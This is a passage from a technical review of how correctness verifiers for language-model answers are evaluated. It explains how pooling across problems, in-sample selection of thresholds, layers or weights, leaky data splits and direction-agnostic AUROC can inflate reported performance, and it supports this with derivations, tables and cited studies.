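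This fits Bulut's finding that the first tokens contain little information about the particular attempt. The two studies appear to disagree on difficulty. Bulut's pooled AUROC faded within 32 tokens, while Zhou and colleagues' difficulty ranking improved up to about 1,000. This could be because Bulut's probe used only the four most recent tokens at each point, while Zhou and colleagues averaged over every token so far, which reduces the noise from individual words.

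### Code before and after the model writes it

Campos and colleagues found a similar gap for programs. They trained their predictors on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on programs in another, and no problem appeared in both sets. The predictors included the model's own probability of YES when asked whether a program is correct, a probe on its hidden states and several variants that use only selected directions in those states. Across all methods and both models, pooled AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.81, while within-problem AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.64.

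The trained methods were an exception when training and test programs were in the same language, reaching within-problem AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.78 on programs written by gpt-oss-20b. This signal is useful for selection, but most of it disappeared when the test programs were in a different language from the training programs.

Campos and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on hidden states from three positions, which helps to separate the problem from the program. These are the results without language shift:

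| Source of the hidden state | Qwen3-Coder, pooled | Qwen3-Coder, within problem | gpt-oss, pooled | gpt-oss, within problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, before any code | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| End of the program | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| Separate judging prompt | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |

With Qwen3-Coder, the pooled AUROC is 0.891 from the prompt alone and 0.895 after the model has written the program, so reporting only the second figure would hide how much the prompt already predicts. The within-problem column shows that the later state contains a little extra information. With gpt-oss, the pooled AUROC rises by 0.14 once the program exists and the within-problem AUROC rises by 0.26, so that probe clearly uses information about the program.

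A probe at the end of the prompt uses only the question, so in principle it gives every answer to the same problem the same score, and its within-problem AUROC should be exactly 0.5. The reported values, including those under language shift, range from 0.478 to 0.531. Small numerical differences between runs may have broken the ties. Departures from 0.5 of this size mean little, and the judging prompt's 0.553 with Qwen3-Coder is only slightly outside the range.

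*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) reports a comparable result with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token predicted whether the model's first program would be correct with an AUROC of 0.881 ± 0.008 across 50 splits. Long prompts might describe harder tasks, so Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length from every dimension of the hidden state. The probe's AUROC was still 0.842, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

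The probe therefore predicts difficulty well, and it uses more than the length of the task description to do so. Its score cannot reflect the particular program, because the model has not yet made any of the random choices that distinguish one attempt from another. On these tasks and with this model, a pooled AUROC of 0.88 from a probe applied after generation would be no evidence that the probe detects errors in the code.

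Beating the prompt-only figure would be better evidence, but not conclusive. A model may form a better estimate of a problem's difficulty as it works on it, and Zhou and colleagues' difficulty ranking improved with longer openings. A probe applied later in the attempt could therefore reach a higher pooled AUROC without being able to tell a correct program from an incorrect one for the same problem. Comparing attempts at the same problem tests this ability directly.

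Researchers can also build that comparison into training. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro and Devanbu, 2025) derives a correctness signal from the differences between hidden states for correct and incorrect programs that address the same task, so anything the two states share because of the task cancels out. Across four models, the signal ranked programs better than their probability or the model's stated confidence did, and it could select better programs without running tests. This is evidence that hidden states contain information beyond the difficulty of the task.

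A verifier trained on same-task differences still needs a within-problem evaluation, because this training does not keep difficulty out of the final score. LAT, one of Campos and colleagues' methods, also finds its direction from such differences, but it then projects each new program's whole hidden state onto that direction, including any information about the task. For Qwen3-Coder under language shift, LAT had a pooled AUROC of 0.799, while no method exceeded 0.64 within problems.

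### When pooled rates predict the benefit of selection

Treating difficulty as evidence about attempts can lead to poor decisions about how to use a verifier. Suppose a system samples many attempts at a problem and returns one at random from those that a judge accepts. If the pass rate is p and the judge accepts a share t of correct attempts and f of incorrect ones, the probability of returning a correct attempt approaches

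tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

as the number of attempts grows. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives this limit as part of a method for dividing a computing budget between more attempts and more verification. To use it, a developer must estimate t and f, and it is tempting to estimate them once from all problems together.

In an invented example, half of the problems have a pass rate of 0.8 and the other half have a pass rate of 0.2. The judge accepts 90% of attempts at the easy problems and 10% of attempts at the hard ones, whether or not they are correct. Using this judge to select an attempt at each problem yields a correct one half of the time on average, the same as choosing at random.

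In the pooled data, though, the judge accepts 74% of correct attempts and 26% of incorrect ones, because four fifths of the correct attempts are at easy problems. With these rates, the formula gives 0.92 for easy problems and 0.42 for hard ones, or 0.67 on average. It therefore forecasts a gain of 17 percentage points, although the true gain is zero.

Iyengar found a less extreme version on GPQA. Eight language models had judged 100 attempts at each question, and Iyengar compared one randomly chosen judge's verdict with the majority of nine such verdicts. The gains below are in percentage points of correct final answers.

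| Attempts per question | Real gain | Forecast from pooled rates | Forecast from each question's own rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 64 | 4.8 | 10.0 | 4.6 |

Pooled rates correctly predicted that more verdicts would help, but overstated the benefit at least twofold. Keeping each calibration question's own attempts and acceptance rates together removed almost all of the error. Iyengar also tried a more flexible model of how difficulty varies, but it did no better, so the error came from using the same judge rates for every question.

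Judges' acceptance rates vary with difficulty in other data. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) tested 15 models as verifiers on 12 benchmarks. The verifiers recognised correct answers more reliably on easier problems, but their ability to reject incorrect answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Most correct attempts come from easy problems, so a pooled acceptance rate for correct attempts mainly describes easy problems and will be too high for hard ones. On GPQA, Iyengar found that acceptance rates for correct and incorrect attempts both varied with difficulty, which makes the error from pooling harder to predict.

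A developer can still choose well between configurations using a bad forecast, because only their ranking matters and an error that affects all of them equally doesn't change it. On GPQA, a planner that ignored the link between judge accuracy and difficulty chose configurations that were, on average, only 0.11 percentage points worse than the best available in hindsight. Taking the link into account reduced this gap to 0.02 points.

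The loss was larger on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues that agents try to fix. The planner chose how strict a language model should be when accepting proposed fixes. It lost 2.36 points relative to the best choice with pooled rates, compared with 0.33 when rates could vary by issue. A fixed threshold of 0.5 lost 2.62 points, so planning with pooled rates was only 0.26 points better than not planning.

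The verifier in this last case was good at comparing attempts at the same issue. Its AUROC was 0.75 within issues and 0.79 pooled, a much smaller gap than for the token statistics. Difficulty therefore does not dominate every verifier's score, but pooled acceptance rates can still mislead planning when the AUROC gap is small.

### When difficulty is the right signal

Pooled AUROC is a reasonable measure when a reviewer is deciding which answers to check, or when a system declines to answer because its score is low. In both cases, knowing that a problem is hard is a good reason for caution.

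Campos and colleagues tested this use directly by predicting whether at least half of a problem's sampled programs were correct. For Qwen3-Coder, averaging each method's scores over a problem's programs gave AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.91 on LiveCodeBench and the three language sets. The model's probability of YES, which requires no labelled training data, had an AUROC of 0.77 whether or not the language had changed.

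Allocating attempts is another case. Zhou and colleagues designed a system that uses the logit gap twice. It averages the gap over the first 1,000 tokens of each response and keeps sampling until 32 responses exceed a threshold or it has 256 in total. Questions that are hard for the model therefore tend to get more attempts. The system then chooses the final answer by a weighted vote, giving more weight to responses with a higher average gap over their last 500 tokens. The researchers set the threshold for each model using a separate data set.

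| Number of attempts | Accuracy, ordinary majority vote | Accuracy, weighted vote | Relative token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 for every question | 78.71% | 79.71% | 1.000 |
| Set by the opening tokens | 78.44% | 79.54% | 0.176 |

The complete system raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54% while using 17.6% of the tokens. As the table shows, all of the token savings came from allocation by early certainty, which uses information about difficulty and lowered accuracy by 0.27 points when combined with an ordinary vote. The weighted vote, which uses the weaker information about individual responses, added 1.10 points without further sampling and helped four of the five models.

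A smaller fixed number of attempts per question would also save a great deal, because votes often settle well before 256 attempts. The saving therefore doesn't isolate the value of the difficulty signal, and a fair comparison would be with a fixed allocation that uses the same number of tokens. The rule may also give the most attempts to questions the model can never solve, where extra attempts don't help.

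An evaluation that uses a cross-problem metric for these jobs should have the same mix of easy and hard problems as the intended use, because pooled AUROC changes with the mix. It should also include a question-only predictor. If a probe on the prompt performs as well as a verifier that needs the finished answer, the system can decide where to send a problem before it generates anything.

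## In-sample scoring: thresholds, weights, layers and reference sets

In-sample scoring means fitting or choosing part of a verifier on the same attempts used to measure its performance. In any finite sample, correct and incorrect attempts differ by chance in many small ways. Fitting and selection exploit some of these differences, so the measured performance includes an advantage that disappears on new attempts. This can inflate a result even when every comparison is between attempts at the same problem.

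The part may be a threshold, a network layer, a probe's weights or a set of labelled reference attempts. The table gives average results for verifiers that would score at chance on new problems. These averages come from original derivations, explained below. The first three rows assume 50 correct and 50 incorrect attempts, and the last assumes pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| What the verifier takes from the test data | Metrics inflated | Average result |
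|---|---|---|
| The best threshold | Accuracy, F1, balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy 0.56 |
| The best of 32 independent layers | AUROC and the threshold metrics | AUROC 0.62 |
| The average of each class, in 100 dimensions | AUROC and the threshold metrics | AUROC 0.92 |
| Labels of four other attempts at each test problem | Mainly pooled AUROC and the threshold metrics | Pooled AUROC 0.77 |

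### Thresholds

Choosing the threshold that scores best on the test data overstates accuracy, F1 and balanced accuracy, but not AUROC, which does not depend on the choice of threshold.

To see by how much, put n correct and n incorrect attempts in random order and go down the list from the highest score, adding 1 for each correct attempt and subtracting 1 for each incorrect one. If the highest running total is H, the best threshold lies at that point in the list, and the balanced accuracy there is 1/2 + H/(2n). Averaged over all random orders, this comes to

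1/2 + (4ⁿ / C(2n, n) − 1) / (4n),

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items out of 2n. For n = 50 the result is 0.56. It is 0.62 for n = 10 and 0.52 for n = 500, so the inflation is minor in a large test set but can matter when researchers tune a separate threshold for each of several small subsets.

F1 needs more care because its baseline is 0.67, not 0.5, when half of the attempts are correct. Accepting every attempt gives that score, and it is one of the available thresholds, so a useless verifier's tuned F1 can never be lower.

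A threshold does affect AUROC if the researcher turns the scores into yes-or-no verdicts first. AUROC then equals balanced accuracy and inherits its inflation.

Process reward models give each step of a solution a continuous score, so researchers need a threshold to locate errors with them. *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark for this task, has four subsets (GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and OmniMath). *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) reports F1 on each subset and the average of the four. If a researcher tunes the threshold on one subset, that subset's F1 is in-sample, and a quarter of its inflation carries over to the average. The other three F1 scores remain out-of-sample, although a threshold that works well on easy problems may work poorly on hard ones.

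A reader cannot tell from the subset scores whether such tuning took place. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* reports that the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has an F1 of 82.4 on GSM8K and between 66.3 and 77.6 on the other subsets. GPT-4o, which is prompted as a judge and has no threshold on step scores, drops further, from 79.2 to between 51.4 and 63.6, because GSM8K is the easiest subset. A reader therefore has to find out where the threshold came from, and can leave GSM8K out of the average if the threshold was chosen on it.

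### The best of many layers or features

Training a probe on hidden states requires choosing a layer, and using token statistics requires choosing a statistic and a part of the answer to average it over. Reporting the highest test AUROC among the candidates overstates performance, even if none of them was fitted to the test data.

The size of the effect depends on how much AUROC varies by chance. For n₊ correct and n₋ incorrect attempts, independent of one another and with no tied scores, the standard error of a useless verifier's AUROC is

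√((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋)).

With 50 of each, this is 0.058. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 32 useless layers has an average AUROC of 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.058 = 0.62. Other cases follow in the same way:

| Independent candidates | 50 correct, 50 incorrect | 200 of each | 500 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
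| 5 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 32 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Neighbouring layers hold similar information, so their AUROCs tend to rise and fall together, and picking the best layer raises the score less. If the AUROCs of every pair of layers have correlation ρ, the average gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9, the best of 32 layers averages 0.54, compared with 0.62 if the AUROCs were uncorrelated.

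Repeated attempts at the same problem have the opposite effect because they resemble one another. 100 attempts at ten problems provide less independent evidence than one attempt at each of 100 problems. This makes both the standard error of a pooled AUROC and the gain from picking the best layer larger than the formula gives.

If one layer is far better than the rest, selecting the best layer inflates the score only a little, because researchers would pick that layer on almost any sample. The inflation is greatest when many candidates perform about equally well.

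Cross-validation alone does not prevent in-sample scoring. It divides the problems into folds and scores each fold with a probe trained on the others, so no probe is scored on problems used to fit its weights. But a researcher who then compares the resulting AUROCs across layers and reports the highest has still chosen the layer in-sample. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports a probe of a diffusion language model whose layer was chosen this way.

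Selection can also bias a comparison between methods when one has more layers to choose from. Campos and colleagues had between 25 and 49 layers to choose from for their ordinary probe and for LAT, but only four to seven for their causal methods, which need several hours of computing per layer. If all the layers were useless and independent, and the best were chosen and scored on the same problems, it would score on average 2.2 standard errors above chance with 49 layers but only 1.0 with four. Campos and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing the layer on one set of problems and measuring its performance on another.

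### Fitted weights

Fitting thousands of weights can inflate in-sample AUROC far more than choosing one layer out of 32. *Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) reports AUROC on both training and test data for 18 probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly. Each probe is a logistic regression on the hidden states at the last prompt token, combined across several layers. There is one probe for each combination of three models, three benchmarks and two prompts (direct answer or step-by-step reasoning).

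Training AUROC was between 0.95 and 1.00 in all 18 cases. Test AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.86, with an average of 0.63. Four of the cases show how little the training figure reveals:

| Model, benchmark and prompt | Training AUROC | Test AUROC | Test AUROC after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GSM8K, direct answer | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Mistral, ARC-Challenge, direct answer | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
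| Mistral, ARC-Challenge, step by step | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Qwen, ARC-Challenge, direct answer | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The first three probes separate their training data perfectly, but on new problems one is useful, one performs at chance, and the third's result is too uncertain to judge. The Qwen probe has the lowest training score of the four but the second-highest test score.

Each probe had tens of thousands of input features and only about 120 training problems. A linear classifier with at least as many features as examples can normally fit any assignment of labels, even a random one, so a training AUROC of 1.00 is not evidence that the hidden states contain information about correctness.

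Vera also shuffled the training labels, then retrained and retested each probe. The results lay between 0.49 and 0.60, close to the 0.5 expected if no test information leaks into training. The highest, 0.60, is within sampling error of 0.5 because each test set had only about 40 problems. With 20 correct and 20 incorrect answers, the standard error at chance is 0.09.

Probes on the last prompt token use only the question to make predictions, so even their test figures measure only problem difficulty. Holding out data removes the advantage of fitting but doesn't correct for pooling across problems.

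### A reference set that contains the scored attempt

Some verifiers compare each attempt with labelled examples instead of training a classifier. A simple version represents each attempt as a list of d numbers, such as a hidden state, and averages the correct and incorrect attempts separately to get two centroids. An attempt scores higher the closer it is to the correct centroid relative to the incorrect one.

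Suppose each class has n attempts and the numbers are pure noise, independent of one another and of the labels, each with variance σ². An attempt's expected squared distance from the true mean is then dσ². Its distances from the two centroids differ from this in opposite directions:

- If the attempt helped to form its own centroid, it pulled that centroid towards itself, and the expected squared distance shrinks to dσ²(1 − 1/n).
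- The other centroid formed without it, and the chance error in that centroid adds to the distance, which becomes dσ²(1 + 1/n).

Each attempt is therefore closer to its own class by 2dσ²/n on average, although the classes do not differ at all. This gap grows in proportion to d, while the random variation in the score grows only with √d. More dimensions therefore strengthen the false separation. For moderate or large d, the in-sample AUROC is approximately

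Φ(√(d/n)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 50 attempts per class, this gives 0.67 for 10 dimensions, 0.84 for 50, 0.92 for 100 and 0.98 for 200. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so the result would round to 1.00 if all of them varied independently.

In practice they do not. When dimensions are correlated, the formula needs (Σλ)²/Σλ² in place of d, where the λ are the variances along the principal axes of the data. Vera uses this quantity, the participation ratio, to measure effective dimensionality. It can be much smaller than the nominal number of dimensions, which makes the inflation correspondingly weaker.

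The same result holds for the popular difference-of-means probe, which scores an attempt by its projection onto the difference between the two class centroids. Subtracting the centroid verifier's two squared distances cancels the term that does not depend on the class and leaves this projection plus a constant, so the probe and the verifier have exactly the same AUROC. The probe's direction contains d numbers estimated from the labels, although researchers sometimes call it simple because it requires no optimisation.

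A nearest-neighbour verifier is even more vulnerable to in-sample scoring. If the reference set contains the scored attempt, the attempt is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, and gets its own label as its score. AUROC is then 1 for any data without duplicates.

Using test data without their labels is less harmful. Bulut and *A Heckler in the Hidden State* both subtract each problem's average hidden state from the hidden states of its attempts. The average contains no information about which attempts are correct, so subtracting it cannot move correct attempts towards one another as a centroid does. Computing the average requires several attempts at each problem, which may not be available when the verifier is in use.

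### Why leave-one-out errs in the other direction

The obvious correction is to leave the scored attempt out of its own class's centroid, so that it no longer pulls that centroid towards itself. But that centroid is then the average of n − 1 attempts, which makes it slightly less precise than the other class's centroid, the average of n. If the features are pure noise, the attempt's expected squared distance is dσ²(1 + 1/(n − 1)) to its own class's centroid and dσ²(1 + 1/n) to the other. The attempt therefore tends to be slightly farther from its own class, and AUROC falls below 0.5.

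Leave-one-out scoring is also biased, but much less than in-sample scoring. On pure noise with 50 attempts per class and 4,096 independent dimensions, it gives an average AUROC of about 0.46, compared with 1.00 when each attempt stays in its centroid.

In other cases the bias is extreme. One example is a verifier that ignores the attempt it is scoring and outputs the share of correct attempts among all the others. With 50 correct and 50 incorrect attempts, it gives every correct attempt a score of 49/99 and every incorrect one 50/99, so its AUROC is exactly 0.

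Bulut notes that the leave-one-out pass rate has this property within each problem. If S of K attempts are correct, a correct attempt scores (S − 1)/(K − 1) and an incorrect one scores S/(K − 1), so the within-problem AUROC is 0 on every mixed problem. He therefore uses 0.5 rather than 0 as the reference for a verifier with no information about the attempt. The bias has almost no effect on the pooled AUROC of 0.873 he reports for the DeepSeek-R1 attempts, because same-problem pairs are a negligible share of the pairs it compares.

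Cross-validation with larger folds can produce a similar bias. If one fold contains more correct attempts than the others, its training data contain fewer, and the fitted model tends to give lower scores to every attempt in that fold. Pooling the scores from all folds then associates low scores with correct attempts.

Mozaffari and Nadi (2026), in *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles*, measured this effect in classifiers of eye movements. They used ten folds and kept each participant's recordings in one fold. In simulations with no signal, AUROC pooled across folds averaged 0.43 to 0.44 when each participant's recordings all had the same label, and 0.39 when one label was also much rarer than the other. It averaged 0.49 to 0.50 when labels varied within participants.

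They found the same pattern in real data after shuffling the labels. In a comparison of native and non-native readers, pooled AUROC averaged 0.41 when the mix of labels differed between folds. On the tasks where each participant had only one label, giving each fold a similar mix raised the averages to between 0.47 and 0.49. When they also compared only recordings from the same fold, which were all scored by the same fitted model, the averages were between 0.49 and 0.51.

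For a correctness verifier, problems correspond to participants, and a problem the model always or never solves is like a participant with only one label. Such problems are common, so a verifier with a cross-validated AUROC of 0.45 does not necessarily tend to rank incorrect answers above correct ones. The practical effect may be small once the folds are balanced. In Mozaffari and Nadi, 61 of 116 combinations of task and eye-movement measure performed significantly better than shuffled labels under each of the two ways of computing AUROC, and only two combinations were significant under one but not the other.

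### Attempts at one problem in both training and test data

A random split of attempts can leak information even if no attempt appears in both the training and test sets. Hidden states contain much information about the problem, so a flexible probe can learn which training problems the model usually solves. If the test set includes other attempts at these problems, the probe can score them using the pass rate it learned for each problem.

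Suppose a probe recognises each problem perfectly, remembers how many of its k training attempts were correct and has no other information. If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and there are many problems, its pooled AUROC on the test attempts is

1/2 + k / (3(k + 1)).

The probe's AUROC is 0.67 with one training attempt per problem, 0.77 with four and 0.80 with eight, approaching the difficulty-only ceiling of 0.83. On new problems, the same probe would score 0.5. The leak can be larger when pass rates are more extreme, as in the DeepSeek-R1 attempts that Bulut scored.

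A random split can inflate even within-problem AUROC, because the probe may recall answers from training. If many wrong attempts at a training problem end in the same number, the probe may learn that this number is wrong for that problem and then detect it in the test attempts. Recalling only the problem's pass rate does not raise within-problem AUROC, because it gives all test attempts at that problem the same score.

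A problem-grouped split keeps all attempts at a problem on one side, which prevents both kinds of recall. The grouping also has to cover different versions of a problem. Campos and colleagues split their problems once for Python, C++ and Java together, so a probe could not train on a problem in one language and be tested on it in another. Vera likewise kept each problem in the same part of the data under every prompt.

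A random split is appropriate if the verifier will only score new attempts at questions in its training data. For example, a company might have a fixed bank of exam questions and labelled attempts at each one. What the verifier has learned about those questions is then useful, and testing it on new questions would understate its performance.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to divide the problems into three sets: one to fit the weights, one to choose the layer and threshold, and one to compute the reported figure. *VERA* (Xu, Mohd Razak and colleagues, 2026) uses different data for the first two steps in a verifier that estimates whether a judge model's verdict is right. It calculates a difference-of-means direction for each layer on training data, then chooses the layer that best separates right verdicts from wrong on a validation set.

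Setting aside separate validation and test sets leaves fewer problems for testing, which makes the estimated AUROC less precise. Vera divided 200 problems into 120 for training, 40 for validation and 40 for testing. Its test AUROC of 0.57 for Mistral on GSM8K has a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.79, which is compatible with both a useless probe and a good one. Halving this interval would take about four times as many test problems. The small validation set also makes the choice of settings noisy, so the researcher may choose a worse probe than the data could support.

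Grouping by problem adds to this drawback because the number of problems, rather than the number of attempts, then limits the evaluation's precision. If some problems are nearly always solved and others almost never, the folds can also differ widely in their share of correct attempts, which can bias AUROC downward. Researchers can reduce this bias by giving each fold a similar mix of easy and hard problems and calculating AUROC separately in each fold.

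Researchers can make some choices in advance without using any data. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) used layer 16 for its main experiment because that layer lies near the middle of the network. A later comparison of layers found the strongest signal in layer 20, and the paper estimates that using layer 16 instead lowered AUROC only slightly. The true loss could be even smaller, because part of layer 20's lead may be due to selection. A fixed choice can lower AUROC much more if the signal is confined to a few layers.

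Researchers can also let others check that they did not revise their choices after seeing the results. For two text classifiers, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) selected the learning rate and number of training passes by cross-validation grouped by question, without using the test questions. Before the first fit, it recorded a hash of every choice, a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed the choice later.

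Bulut followed a similar procedure to test whether early signals improve on a question-only baseline. He used problem-grouped cross-validation for development, fixed the features, model type and success criterion, and then evaluated once on the test problems. For his secondary outcome, whether fresh attempts limited to 4,096 tokens would usually succeed, adding the 15 early-signal features lowered AUROC from 0.88 to 0.78. Extra features would normally raise AUROC on the data used for fitting. The interval for the change, −0.213 to +0.033, includes zero, so the features may have been useless rather than harmful.

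When there are too few problems for three separate sets, nested cross-validation uses each problem for both fitting and testing, in separate rounds. An outer loop holds out one fold at a time to produce the reported figure. An inner loop splits the remaining data to choose the layer and other settings, and the researcher then refits the probe on that data and scores the held-out fold. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 32 layers, this takes 800 probe fits to choose the layers and five more to produce the test scores. That takes little compute for logistic regression, but a lot for methods that need hours per layer.

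Campos and colleagues used cross-fitting, which requires less compute, only to choose the layer. They trained a predictor for every candidate layer on separate training problems. They then chose the best layer on four fifths of the evaluation problems and measured its performance on the remaining fifth, repeating this over 20 random divisions. The predictors did not need retraining because only the choice of layer changed between divisions. When they tested on a different programming language or benchmark, they chose the layer using only data from the original one.

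The 20 repetitions make the result less dependent on one lucky split, but they reuse the same problems, so they do not provide 20 times as much evidence. A confidence interval should therefore resample whole problems, as Campos and colleagues do, and not treat the repetitions as independent.

Nested cross-validation and cross-fitting may both select a different layer in each fold, so the average score describes the selection procedure rather than any particular verifier. A developer who wants to deploy a verifier still has to choose one layer and one set of weights, and needs new problems to measure how well that verifier works.

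## Counting either sign of a score as success

A score that usually ranks incorrect attempts above correct ones still separates the two groups, and reversing its sign would make it a useful verifier. Some researchers therefore report direction-agnostic AUROC, which is the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. Under this convention, an AUROC of 0.30 counts as 0.70.

Finding out which value is larger requires the labels of the test attempts, so the researcher chooses part of the verifier, its sign, in-sample. Chi calls the convention "oracle-like" because a system that has to select an answer has no such labels. With the alternative, fixed-direction AUROC, the researcher chooses the sign before seeing the test labels.

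Choosing the sign of a score once on a large test set inflates the AUROC little, because there are only two options, but choosing it separately for each problem can make a useless score look moderately good.

### What pure noise earns

The AUROC of a useless verifier varies around 0.5 with a standard error s, which depends on the numbers of correct and incorrect attempts. Direction-agnostic AUROC equals 0.5 plus the distance between AUROC and 0.5. For a normal distribution, the average distance from the centre is √(2/π) standard deviations, so (in an original derivation)

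average direction-agnostic AUROC of noise = 0.5 + 0.80 s.

With 64 attempts at a problem, this gives:

| Correct attempts out of 64 | Standard error s | Direction-agnostic AUROC of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.073 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.110 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.209 | 0.67 |

The normal approximation breaks down when only one attempt is correct. An uninformative score is equally likely to rank that attempt anywhere, so the average direction-agnostic AUROC is 0.75.

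Sampling more attempts at each problem reduces the excess. If half of the attempts are correct, noise averages 0.75 with four attempts, 0.62 with 16 and 0.53 with 256. Adding more problems does not help, because no problem can have a value below 0.5 to offset those above it. For 64 problems with eight correct attempts each, noise would average 0.59, with a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 0.60. A confidence interval that excludes 0.5 is therefore no evidence of a signal when the sign is chosen per problem.

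The inflation is smaller when the score is somewhat informative, because the measured AUROC then falls on the wrong side of 0.5 by chance less often. If the true AUROC is 0.60 and s is 0.11, the direction-agnostic AUROC averages 0.62.

### One sign for the test set or one per problem

The table compares three ways of setting the sign of a useless verifier's score, using the same 64 problems with eight correct attempts each. The values are averages of within-problem AUROC.

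| How the researcher sets the sign | Average AUROC of noise |
|---|---|
| Before seeing the test labels | 0.50 |
| Once, for the whole test set | 0.51 |
| Separately for each problem | 0.59 |

If one sign is chosen for all problems, the standard error of the average over problems is 0.110/√64 = 0.014, so the excess is about 0.01. It would be larger with only a few problems. If the verifier has a clear signal, the excess is almost zero, because the sign chosen using the test labels would nearly always be the one that also works on new problems.

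Choosing a score's sign separately for each problem can also be misleading when there is no noise. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.7 on half of the problems and 0.3 on the other half. Its direction-agnostic AUROC is 0.7 on every problem, but its fixed-direction AUROC averages 0.5 with either sign.

This score is useless for selection. If a system makes two attempts at a problem with pass rate p and returns the one with the higher score, the probability of returning a correct attempt is

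p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC.

At a pass rate of 0.5, this is 60% on the first half of the problems and 40% on the second. The average is 50%, the same as choosing at random.

The score would be useful if the system could predict the right sign from information available beforehand, such as the problem's topic. If the prediction is right with probability q, the average AUROC is 0.3 + 0.4q, which is 0.6 for a predictor that is right three times out of four. The predictor would then be part of the verifier and would also need testing on new problems.

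Researchers can also choose a sign for each group of attempts. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) studied answers that six language models gave to questions with supporting passages. The score measures how well an answer's sentences match the passages, and it should be lower for answers with hallucinations, which are claims that the passages do not support. The AUROC on 875 test answers was 0.556. On average, answers with hallucinations scored lower, as expected, for the three Llama models, but higher for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B. When Shen reversed the sign for those last three models, the AUROC rose to 0.669. Shen presents this as evidence that opposite signals had cancelled out, not as a performance claim.

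The AUROC of 0.669 may instead mostly reflect which models hallucinate more, just as a pooled AUROC can reflect which problems are hard. When the groups were evaluated separately, AUROC was 0.524 for the Llama models and 0.509 for the other three together, so reversing a sign barely changes how well the score ranks pairs within either group. The gain must come from pairs that span the two groups. Reversing one group's sign moves all of its scores relative to the other group's, and the Llama models hallucinate about 41% of the time, compared with 17% for the others. At these rates, a score that identified only the group would have an AUROC of about 0.64 (an original calculation).

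One model, GPT-3.5, did show a marked reversal. Its AUROC was 0.244, nearly three standard errors below 0.5, but its test set contained only about 11 hallucinated answers.

### Reading a flip rate

The flip rate is the share of problems on which reversing the score's sign gives a higher AUROC. If the rate is near 0%, the intended sign works on almost every problem. If it is near 100%, the intended sign is wrong on almost every problem, but the direction is still consistent, so multiplying all the scores by −1 fixes it. If the rate is near 50%, no single sign works across problems.

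Chi reports flip rates without defining them. For P(True), the model's judgement of its own answer, Chi gives a median direction-agnostic AUROC of 0.911 and a flip rate of 97.3%, and treats the high rate as a sign of instability. Under the definition above, it would instead be a sign of consistency, and reversing the score once would produce a strong verifier. A version of the same verifier with examples in its prompt had a flip rate of only 27.9%, so the reversal could simply come from a difference in how the two versions code "true" and "false". A fixed-direction AUROC would settle the matter, but Chi doesn't report one for either version. A rate of 97.3% is also impossible with the 62 problems in that comparison, though it matches 36 out of 37. Some problems may have dropped out because all their attempts had the same score.

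Flip rates are noisy. With 62 problems and a score that has no preferred direction, chance alone gives rates between about 38% and 62%. A weak but consistent score also flips on some problems. If its true AUROC is 0.60 on every problem and s is 0.11, the reversed sign looks better on 18% of them.

The flip rate also ignores how far each AUROC is from 0.5, so it needs to be read together with the direction-agnostic figure. If the average distance is the same on flipped and unflipped problems, then

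fixed-direction AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2 × flip rate) × (direction-agnostic AUROC − 0.5).

A direction-agnostic AUROC of 0.72 with a flip rate of 25% would correspond to a fixed-direction AUROC of 0.61, for example.

Chi's results for the entropy of the final token do not fit this pattern. The flip rate was 75.8% for a Qwen model and 93.8% for a Llama model, so a sign learned from other problems should have been right most of the time. But the learned sign was right on only 41% to 47% of problems, and AUROC fell from 0.72–0.75 to 0.47–0.48 when all problems shared one sign.

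The entropy of the first token depends only on the prompt, so it should be the same for every attempt at a problem. Its fixed-direction AUROC was exactly 0.500, but its direction-agnostic AUROC was 0.726 for Qwen and 0.671 for Llama. Its flip rates, 74.2% for Qwen and 95.3% for Llama, were almost the same as those of the final token.

Leave-one-out scoring could explain this. It biases AUROC downward, and direction-agnostic scoring turns that bias into apparent skill. For example, the leave-one-out pass rate has a within-problem AUROC of 0, which would become 1 under direction-agnostic scoring. If small numerical differences between runs broke the ties in first-token entropy, the two scoring methods together could produce both the high AUROCs and the high flip rates. Repeating the leave-one-out step with shuffled labels would test this explanation.

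### The permutation null

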